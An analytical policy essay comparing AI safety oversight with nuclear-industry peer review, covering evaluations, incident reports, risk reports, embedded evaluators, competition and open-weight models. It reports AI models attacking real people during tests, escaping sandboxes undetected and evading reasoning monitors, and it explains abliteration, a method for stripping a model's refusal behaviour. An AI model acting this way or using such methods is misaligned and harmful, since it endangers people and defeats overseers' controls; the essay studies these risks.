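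Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real.

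This is sound advice, and it makes a good test result a much weaker reason for confidence, although a bad result is still a good reason to worry.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognize them. Models from late 2025 could not reliably tell some coding tests from ordinary work. Evaluators can also suppress the part of a model's internal activity that represents being tested and see whether its behavior changes. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab, notes that evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview used this kind of method, but the method requires access to the model's internals that outside evaluators often lack.

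Companies can also monitor models in real use, but this is getting harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will miss any steps the model doesn't write down.

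In another of the institute's tests, the monitor saw only the model's actions. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape from the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The institute tested a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and the figure excludes the many runs in which the model refused to try.

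### Incident reports

Incidents are the closest thing AI has to scrams. The institute's July test is a good example because the number of runs is known. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. Even with so few runs, the 95 percent interval is only about 11 to 35 percent, which is far more informative than a long record without accidents.

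But the rate applies only to that setup, in which the model had internet access and lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's general releases. It doesn't show how often the model misbehaves for ordinary customers.

The incident also led to fixes, which are the main purpose of INPO's event reports. UK AISI published an account of what had happened and paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming them, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring of tests while they run. Other laboratories can make the same changes without having an incident of their own.

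Incident counts are a much less reliable way to compare companies. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins by its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. The company discovered the missing set in August while gathering material for METR.

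Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search makes the count more believable, but it also shows that the count depends on how hard a company looks. A company that had stopped after the first search would have reported fewer incidents, and a company that never searched could have reported none.

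Companies also define incidents differently. OpenAI has sent notices to 100 outside organizations about its models' behavior, while Anthropic counts four break-ins, so these figures don't show that Anthropic is 25 times safer. A useful count would need a common definition of an incident, a duty to search for incidents and a measure of use to divide by, such as hours of work by AI agents. The nuclear industry had all of these for scrams, and its instruments recorded every scram automatically.

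### Risk Reports and outside reviews

Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the threats the company considers, the test results, the safeguards, the risk that remains and why the company thinks the benefits justify it. It must also disclose missed safety goals and important changes in practice.

A written argument can include dangers that a count would miss. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) expected little from Anthropic's risk reports but found that the 186-page August report contained alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, but readers still have to assume that it left out nothing worse.

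The company also largely assesses itself. Its staff write the report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, normally get the report afterwards. They have to approve it only if the argument relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models would create anyway.

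The Trust can ask for an outside review of all or part of a report, and Anthropic must then arrange one, although it may keep the result private. Otherwise the policy requires a review only if the report covers a model that, in Anthropic's judgment, has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not assess the conclusions. The reviewing organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must have no family or romantic ties to Anthropic's staff.

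In practice, Anthropic has sought reviews without waiting for the two conditions to hold. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered a trial version of the company's risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) said that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

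Their terms have varied, however. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not remove anything, but a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish has a reason to soften criticism.

### What embedded evaluators can see

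Embedded evaluators are the most ambitious substitute for a simple measure of safety. Anthropic began by hiring the consulting firm Accenture in September, but admitted it would be better for a shared fund or the government to pay for the evaluation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

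The six answer to METR, which publishes its findings. Anthropic says it can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts. METR may disclose that Anthropic had something removed and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

The first major result came on November 5. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so outsiders lost the material they would most need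 to form their own view.

A committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. On December 4, Anthropic declined to provide it because the evidence could help other developers speed up. In its letter to the committee, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

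Anthropic has a real argument for redacting this evidence, since publishing methods for faster AI research could make the AI race more dangerous. But a regulator could read the evidence without publishing it, much as NRC inspectors read INPO's reports at the plant. That would at least let someone outside the company decide whether each redaction was necessary.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, and that evaluators should for now act more like scientists producing evidence than like auditors. Published evidence would let competitors copy good methods and let outside scientists join the debate over standards. It would also show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

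Some critics put METR in the second group. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people, that its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges the social ties, but it has twice disputed Anthropic's reasoning in public, which is some evidence that it is not merely friendly. METR may also be able to hire more people, since it reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

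Karpf also raised the point about authority, which is harder to answer because no law requires Anthropic to keep METR in its offices. Anthropic planned to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

Evaluators at one company also can't show how that company compares with another. INPO judges every plant against the same objectives, so a chief executive can see how a plant compares with others. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has warned that AI evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. A weaker model can also outperform a stronger one if the software around it provides better tools. SAFA's plan to certify auditors could help if the auditors had to run the same tests in the same way at every company, with the same tools and similar access to the models.

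## Whether competition defeats voluntary restraint

An AI company may release a new model that it knows needs more safety work, because waiting could give the market to a competitor. Nuclear operators seldom faced this problem in the 1980s, when INPO was establishing itself.

### Why a utility could afford to wait

Most American utilities then had the exclusive right to supply electricity in their territories. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) explains that state regulators set prices to cover a utility's running costs and pay it a return on its investment in plants. When a reactor shut down, the utility ran more expensive plants instead, and the regulator usually let it charge customers for the difference. States could refuse to make customers pay for a badly run reactor, but they rarely did, partly because they did not want to seem to discourage safety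 shutdowns.

A long closure could still be costly, as it was at Peach Bottom. Some states also began to reward utilities for running their plants well, and by the end of 1990 such schemes covered sixty reactors in sixteen states. But these schemes paid a utility for its own performance, and it gained almost nothing when a reactor in the next state closed for six months, because it could not sign up the other utility's customers.

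Reactor technology also changed slowly. A reactor took many years to build and then ran for decades on much the same design, and American utilities ordered no new ones in the 1980s. If an operator closed a plant to replace its pumps, other operators did not get much better reactors in the meantime.

### What happened when reactors had to compete

In the late 1990s, many U.S. states opened electricity generation to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities transferred 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. At a typical price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a plant with 2,000 megawatts of capacity earned $120,000 an hour and spent about $14,000 of that on fuel. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to protect that revenue.

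Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. If fires had fallen by 30 percent at the first group and 20 percent at the second, for example, only the 10-point difference would count as an effect of the sale. This removes the influence of anything that affected all reactors alike, such as stricter NRC inspections. Hausman also adjusted for differences in the reactors' size and technology.

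The results were mildly encouraging. Hausman reports that the reactors with new owners had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious NRC enforcement actions, and that their workers received less radiation. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Davis and Wolfram found that the plants' output rose by about 10 percent of capacity, worth around $2.5 billion a year, mostly because the plants shut down less often and for less time. Davis and Wolfram also estimated that automatic shutdowns fell. The decrease was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09), but the estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 5 percent.

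The improvement in safety may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. The more cautious conclusion is that competition did not visibly make reactors more dangerous, rather than that it made them safer.

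Hausman's explanation is that profit-seeking owners have good reason to maintain their plants, because an unsafe event often closes a plant and a closed plant earns nothing. But Hausman stresses that this depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants. An owner would also bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and has less reason to repair a plant it expects to close soon. The available data don't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly.

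The study is good evidence that the profit motive can favor safety. It is weaker evidence about a race to release a better product first. The new owners were competing to keep old reactors running, and electricity from one plant is interchangeable with electricity from another, so no owner could win the market that way.

### What an AI company loses by waiting

The leader in the AI market can change within a year. According to *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停*, an analysis from the Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技, OpenAI's revenue was about three times Anthropic's in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic overtook it and made its first profit, while OpenAI was still losing money.

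The companies have also committed to very large spending. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly said in the spring that it had promised to spend up to $600 billion renting servers over five years. A utility also had large fixed costs, but its regulator set prices to cover them, whereas OpenAI has to keep finding customers to cover its costs.

New models appear every few months. OpenAI got permission for a general release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and had released GPT-6.2 by November. A company that waited three months for more tests might therefore have to compete against a newer generation of models. 腾讯科技 expects developers, business customers and investors to leave such a company. Releasing a model carelessly may look less risky, since customers did not visibly punish OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face.

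### A two-company game

Suppose two companies each have a model that needs several more months of safety work. Each can pause to do the work or race to release. The numbers below show how well one company does, in arbitrary units, depending on what it and its rival choose.

| The company's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 8 | 2 |
| Race, with no penalty | 10 | 4 |
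| Race, with a penalty of 3 | 7 | 1 |

Suppose there is no penalty for racing. If its rival pauses, a company gets a payoff of 10 by racing and 8 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 4 by racing and 2 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and get 4 each, although they would get 8 each if both paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when neither company is greedy or reckless and both would sincerely prefer to slow down.

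A penalty of 3 for racing makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, a company now gets 7 by racing and 8 by pausing. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 2 by pausing. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect, because without a penalty a company gains 2 by racing in either case. If both companies pause, neither is penalized and each gets 8, so both should want somebody to impose the penalty. This gives Amodei and Hassabis a reasonable basis for requesting laws that would bind their own companies.

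Penalties other than fines, such as closing a reactor, work in the same way, which is why Hausman's result depends on the NRC. A company would also pause without outside pressure if it expected to lose enough from an accident.

Companies might manage without a penalty if they play the game repeatedly. Each could pause for as long as the other does, and race forever after if the other cheats. A cheat gains 2 once (10 instead of 8) but loses 4 in every later round (4 instead of 8). If a company values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, cheating does not pay when

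4*d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 2

which means that *d* must be at least 1/3. Most companies are probably patient enough for that. But they would also have to notice cheating quickly, although training happens in private, and the cheat must not gain a permanent lead. If AI soon does most AI research, a company that gets ahead in one round could win all the later ones, and the threat of retaliation would be worthless.

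Now suppose a third company outside the agreement takes much of the market while the first two pause. Pausing together then gives each of them 3 instead of 8, and the other numbers stay the same. Racing together gives each of them 4, so they would rather race even if they trusted each other completely.

The penalty of 3 is no longer enough to sustain the agreement either. If its partner pauses, a company gets 7 by racing, even after the penalty, and 3 by pausing. The penalty would have to be above 7 to keep both companies from racing, but they would then be worse off than with no agreement, so they would have good reason to oppose it. A rule that also bound the outsider could restore the original payoff of 8.

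The numbers are invented and cover only the companies' gains and losses. A government might reasonably want a pause that left both companies worse off if it protected enough other people.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, even if its competitors did not stop. The promise was in its first safety framework, from September 2023.

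Anthropic's promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that it originally applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version of the framework made the exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also have to press the US government to act.

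Many people thought the promise was firmer than this. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, although it could always revise the policy.

Anthropic removed the promise on February 24, 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company gave the same basic reason as in the two-company game. It argued that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

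There were other reasons. A pause would have been so expensive that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit when a model crossed a threshold, and the thresholds were ambiguous enough to make this easy. Some of the strongest safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to implement alone. A report by the research organization RAND, which Anthropic cites, says that protecting a model from the most capable governments' hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would step in by the time models became this dangerous, but federal action had been slow.

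The argument about competitors is a good reason for a conditional promise, but Anthropic's old policy was already conditional. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had none. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

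Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets out these terms:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will soon, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it does |
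| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic must delay for either of the first two reasons only if it also has strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it often won't have enough information. Evaluators embedded at every company could supply some of it.

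None of these promises covers a close race against a company with poor safeguards. Anthropic would lose the most by pausing in such a race, the situation that people worried about racing have in mind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but this leaves the decision entirely to the company.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They had never thought Anthropic was very likely to pause. They argue that if it kept the promise to pause and then used the exception, it would be tempted to play down how much its own models added to the danger. They think an honest policy is better than one the company won't follow, and that the new public reports on risk partly make up for losing that promise.

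They still see costs in Anthropic's retreat. A report that admits to high risk and justifies going ahead will attract much less attention than a broken promise would have. Other developers might also use the retreat as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

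Williams and Freund also thought a company that blamed a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei has since done much of what they asked, calling for binding rules in June and November.

Other critics are much harsher. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. In November a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

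Anthropic's reasons may well have been sincere, but it gave up the promise before any competitor had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. This is fairly strong evidence for critics' view that voluntary standards need to be backed by law.

### Safeguards that companies did adopt

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to keep its existing protections, or better ones, whatever its competitors do. In May 2025 the company introduced filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and tightened its defenses against theft of its models. It did this alone and, by its own account, at a reasonable cost.

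Anthropic's competitors adopted similar measures, partly under pressure from governments. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have published safety frameworks since Anthropic did, and some have also built filters against biological weapons.

Anthropic has also met at least one of its newer voluntary goals early. The goal was to develop an automated method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished this on October 6, almost three months ahead of its target. The company judged its own success, but against a fairly specific standard.

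A filter costs money and sometimes annoys customers, but it doesn't stop a company from releasing a model, and it can attract customers who worry about misuse. In the two-company game, a company gains 2 more by racing than by pausing. But a safeguard that costs 1 and brings in 2 from cautious customers creates no dilemma, and the company will adopt it whatever its rival does. Competition is a much bigger obstacle to safeguards that take time, because a delay gives customers a reason to go elsewhere.

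### What followed the calls to slow down

Amodei's September 2026 essay tried directly to overcome this competitive obstacle. Altman, one of the rival executives who welcomed it, said that anyone who thought commercial reasons would keep OpenAI from pausing had badly misunderstood the company. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among the major labs, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

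A joint pause carried antitrust risks, so any quick action had to come from companies separately. On November 30, eleven weeks after the essay, Anthropic announced several measures of its own:

- It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It held back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse.
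- It began moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to work on safety and security.
- It began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model in research to make later ones more capable.

The delays are real but short. Amodei thinks the law should require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and Anthropic's trial is less than a quarter as long. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that he thinks even 14 days would prevent the fastest kind of self-improvement, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as it is trained.

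Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the company delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model. This is weak evidence against the idea that markets punish every delay. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers could still use all of Anthropic's current models. Rumors of a breakthrough in code-breaking had also circulated over the weekend, and some investors may have bought shares because of them.

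A delay also does less harm to Anthropic than to a company that is behind. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei suggested Anthropic would not stand still while competitors passed it, and that it hoped to encourage them to support a wider slowdown. This is close to the policy's promise to delay while Anthropic has a lead.

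OpenAI replied within hours by proposing two safety principles for the whole industry. Earlier in November it had published a framework for managing safety throughout a model's life. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also suggested that companies compare their models' capabilities using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A common measure could be useful, since companies cannot agree on how fast to advance until they agree on how to measure progress. But no competitor appears to have delayed a model in response to Anthropic.

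InfoQ found few supporters among the replies to Amodei's and Altman's posts. One user hoped that Google would crush both companies, and another accused them of using fear to win protection from competitors. People who reply to executives online are not typical customers, but their reaction matters because Amodei's "race to the top" works better if customers reward restraint.

January 2027 will be a better test of whether competition defeats voluntary restraint. Amodei has said that Anthropic will delay training further if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development that month. If a competitor has released a stronger model by then, a second delay will hurt Anthropic much more than the first.

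## Whether rules can reach open-weight and foreign developers

The competitor that passes Anthropic in January could be beyond the reach of both SAFA and an American law. Several of the fastest followers are Chinese companies, and many of them publish their model weights for anyone to download. An outsider that takes enough customers can end a joint pause that the other companies would otherwise have kept. DNA suppliers have long had the same problem with companies outside their consortium.

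### Why nobody can recall a released model

A reactor stays in one place. The NRC knows where it is, keeps inspectors there and can order the operators to shut it down. An owner who defied the order would still need fresh fuel every year or two from one of a few suppliers.

An AI model is a file of numbers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company that keeps the file on its own servers can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did within hours of the June export order, but once a company publishes the file, everyone who downloads it has a complete working copy that the company can't withdraw.

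In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compare this problem with the one posed by telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove that equipment from American networks, but workers could find it. A downloaded model can be harder to find because another company can put it in a product under a new name, with nothing to show where it came from.

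Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. One way is to train it further on examples in which it obeys harmful requests. Another, called abliteration, edits the model directly. At each step of its work, a model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, or vector. Engineers record these vectors while the model reads harmful requests, and again while it reads harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *r*, scaled to length 1, that roughly corresponds to refusing. They then subtract that direction from every vector *h*:

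*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*) *r*

Removing the part of a model's internal vector that points toward refusal takes away most of its tendency to refuse but leaves most of its abilities. Engineers can make the change permanent by building it into the weights. For one recent Chinese model, the House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Inspectors therefore have their last good opportunity to test an open-weight model before its release, and they should test it without its safeguards. OpenAI ran a similar test before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. It trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it was still less capable than a closed model the company already sold. Other developers could use this method, but it works only if they agree to test and are willing to cancel a release.

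### What open release is good for

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of the benefits of open models. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for Māori, a language with too few speakers to interest most companies. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These are good reasons not to regulate open models in general, but they have little bearing on frontier models, which carry risks that a cassava model does not, such as helping someone attack a bank.

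Price matters more at the frontier. In September the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on one widely used index and cost 60 percent as much. The House committees found that cost and the freedom to customize were drawing American companies to Chinese models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool in their investigation.

A downloaded model also keeps working if its supplier cuts off access. Foreign customers lost Anthropic's two best models overnight in June, but a German hospital running a model on its own computers would not have been affected. Safety researchers can study a downloaded model's internals without asking its developer. Cheap open models also limit what the leading companies can charge and how much they can dictate to everyone else, which is a large part of what antimonopoly critics want.

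The House committees describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and running on a DeepSeek model. The committees want Americans to use American models, which may bias their account, but the case still shows the problem. The attacker wasn't a DeepSeek customer, so the company had no practical way to cut off access.

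Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against it. That was probably right, since a ban would have removed American open models and left Chinese ones available to anyone willing to ignore the ban.

### How far open models trail

Four companies in China, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), make many of the strongest open-weight models. Mistral, in Paris, published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October. Amazon released Ergo on December 1 as an American alternative.

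How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it. Mozilla used two broader measures of ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, looked only at hacking skills.

| What is compared | Open models' lag | Source |
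|---|---|---|
| Frontier scores, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| Frontier scores, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| Epoch AI's general index of capabilities | About 4 months on average | Mozilla |
| Length of task a model can finish | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can finish doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>). But the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued. The trends may well not continue, since it is easier to copy the leading models than to surpass them.

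The House committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer that found in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Barry's estimate is slightly more reassuring, but the difference hardly matters for policy, because either way a company that holds back a dangerous model gives defenders roughly half a year to prepare before someone else releases a similar one.

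### Distillation

Chinese developers may owe part of this speed to distillation, in which a weaker "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student's developer sends the teacher a huge number of questions, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can also learn how to approach a problem.

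Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but the dispute is about distilling somebody else's model against the owner's terms. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models. It describes a gray market of resellers that hide where requests come from, and says the Chinese government probably knew.

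China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common practice, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry separately called the claims smears.

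Some of the advisory's details are careless. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither model was out by then, and R1 had appeared that January. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have described real conduct but misdated it. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately made similar accusations. In its reply, the ministry doesn't really deny that distillation took place, and mostly argues that it is normal. The accusation looks broadly true, although nobody outside the companies can say how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation.

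Distillation matters for safety because it can transfer a model's skills without its safeguards. It also shortens the lead that a careful company might use for extra testing. A company can prevent distillation by keeping its model private, since distillation requires querying the model, but it then gives up the revenue from selling access.

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet announced that they would share information about distillation campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum and report on them publicly. They had reason to share this information because distillers spread their requests across several companies so that no single company sees the whole campaign. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* doesn't mention distillation by name, but distillation could fit into the Forum's category of threats involving unauthorized access.

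FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a national security think tank, predicts that antitrust law will limit the companies' joint effort. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to be illegal, but they excluded information that could reveal business details or affect prices. Records of suspected distillers contain a lot of customer data, so lawyers have reason to worry about sharing them. The government also promised in July 2025 to create an official center for sharing information about AI threats, but seven months later it had not set an opening date.

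The three companies cooperated quickly here because distillation costs each of them money. This is an unusual form of shared fate because the danger they share is a cheaper competitor, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would police one another. The advisory also encourages companies to subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers. If a company misidentified a customer, an ordinary hospital or law firm could get worse answers without finding out.

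### Who would be outside SAFA

SAFA's first round will probably leave out Meta and most open-weight developers, and SAFA itself would set the capability threshold for including them later. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry, with open-weight developers excluded from writing the standards.

If SAFA's threshold covers only the few most capable models at any moment, an open model that is always four months behind will never qualify, however dangerous it becomes. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to build a complete cyberattack unaided, would cover a closed model first and an open one a few months later. This is better for safety. It would also tell open-weight developers in advance what they would have to do, and give SAFA a few months of experience with closed models before it judged an open one.

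SAFA can declare that a Chinese model meets its threshold, but it cannot make Moonshot submit to a test. Its most realistic source of pressure is large customers that insist on certification. Such pressure would work on developers that want large corporate contracts, but less well when a programmer downloads a model and renames it.

Open-weight developers have also been organizing separately. The Open Secure AI Alliance started on July 27, after the Hugging Face break-in, and had more than 120 members within about a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nvidia, Hugging Face and three other companies drafted its plan for a confidential channel to report AI security incidents and near misses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by then. The White House worsened the division by showing its review framework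 mainly to large companies and leaving out most open-source developers, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

Much of INPO's value came from having every American nuclear operator in one reporting system. Two separate groups of AI companies that don't exchange warnings could miss a recurring fault, as nuclear operators did before Three Mile Island. The alliance and the Frontier Model Forum could easily fix this by sharing their reports with each other, even if they agree on little else.

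### What happened after Chernobyl

During the Cold War, nuclear operators eventually extended peer review to rival countries. On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The crew had pressed the emergency shutdown button, but because of a design flaw, the control rods briefly sped up the reaction as they went in. Engineers had seen the same effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers had not fixed it, and the crew do not seem to have understood the danger.

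Western nuclear operators saw that an accident in a country where they had no influence could turn their own customers and governments against them. Walter Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity generator, led an effort to bring all operators into one organization. Utility leaders met in Paris in 1987 and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell.

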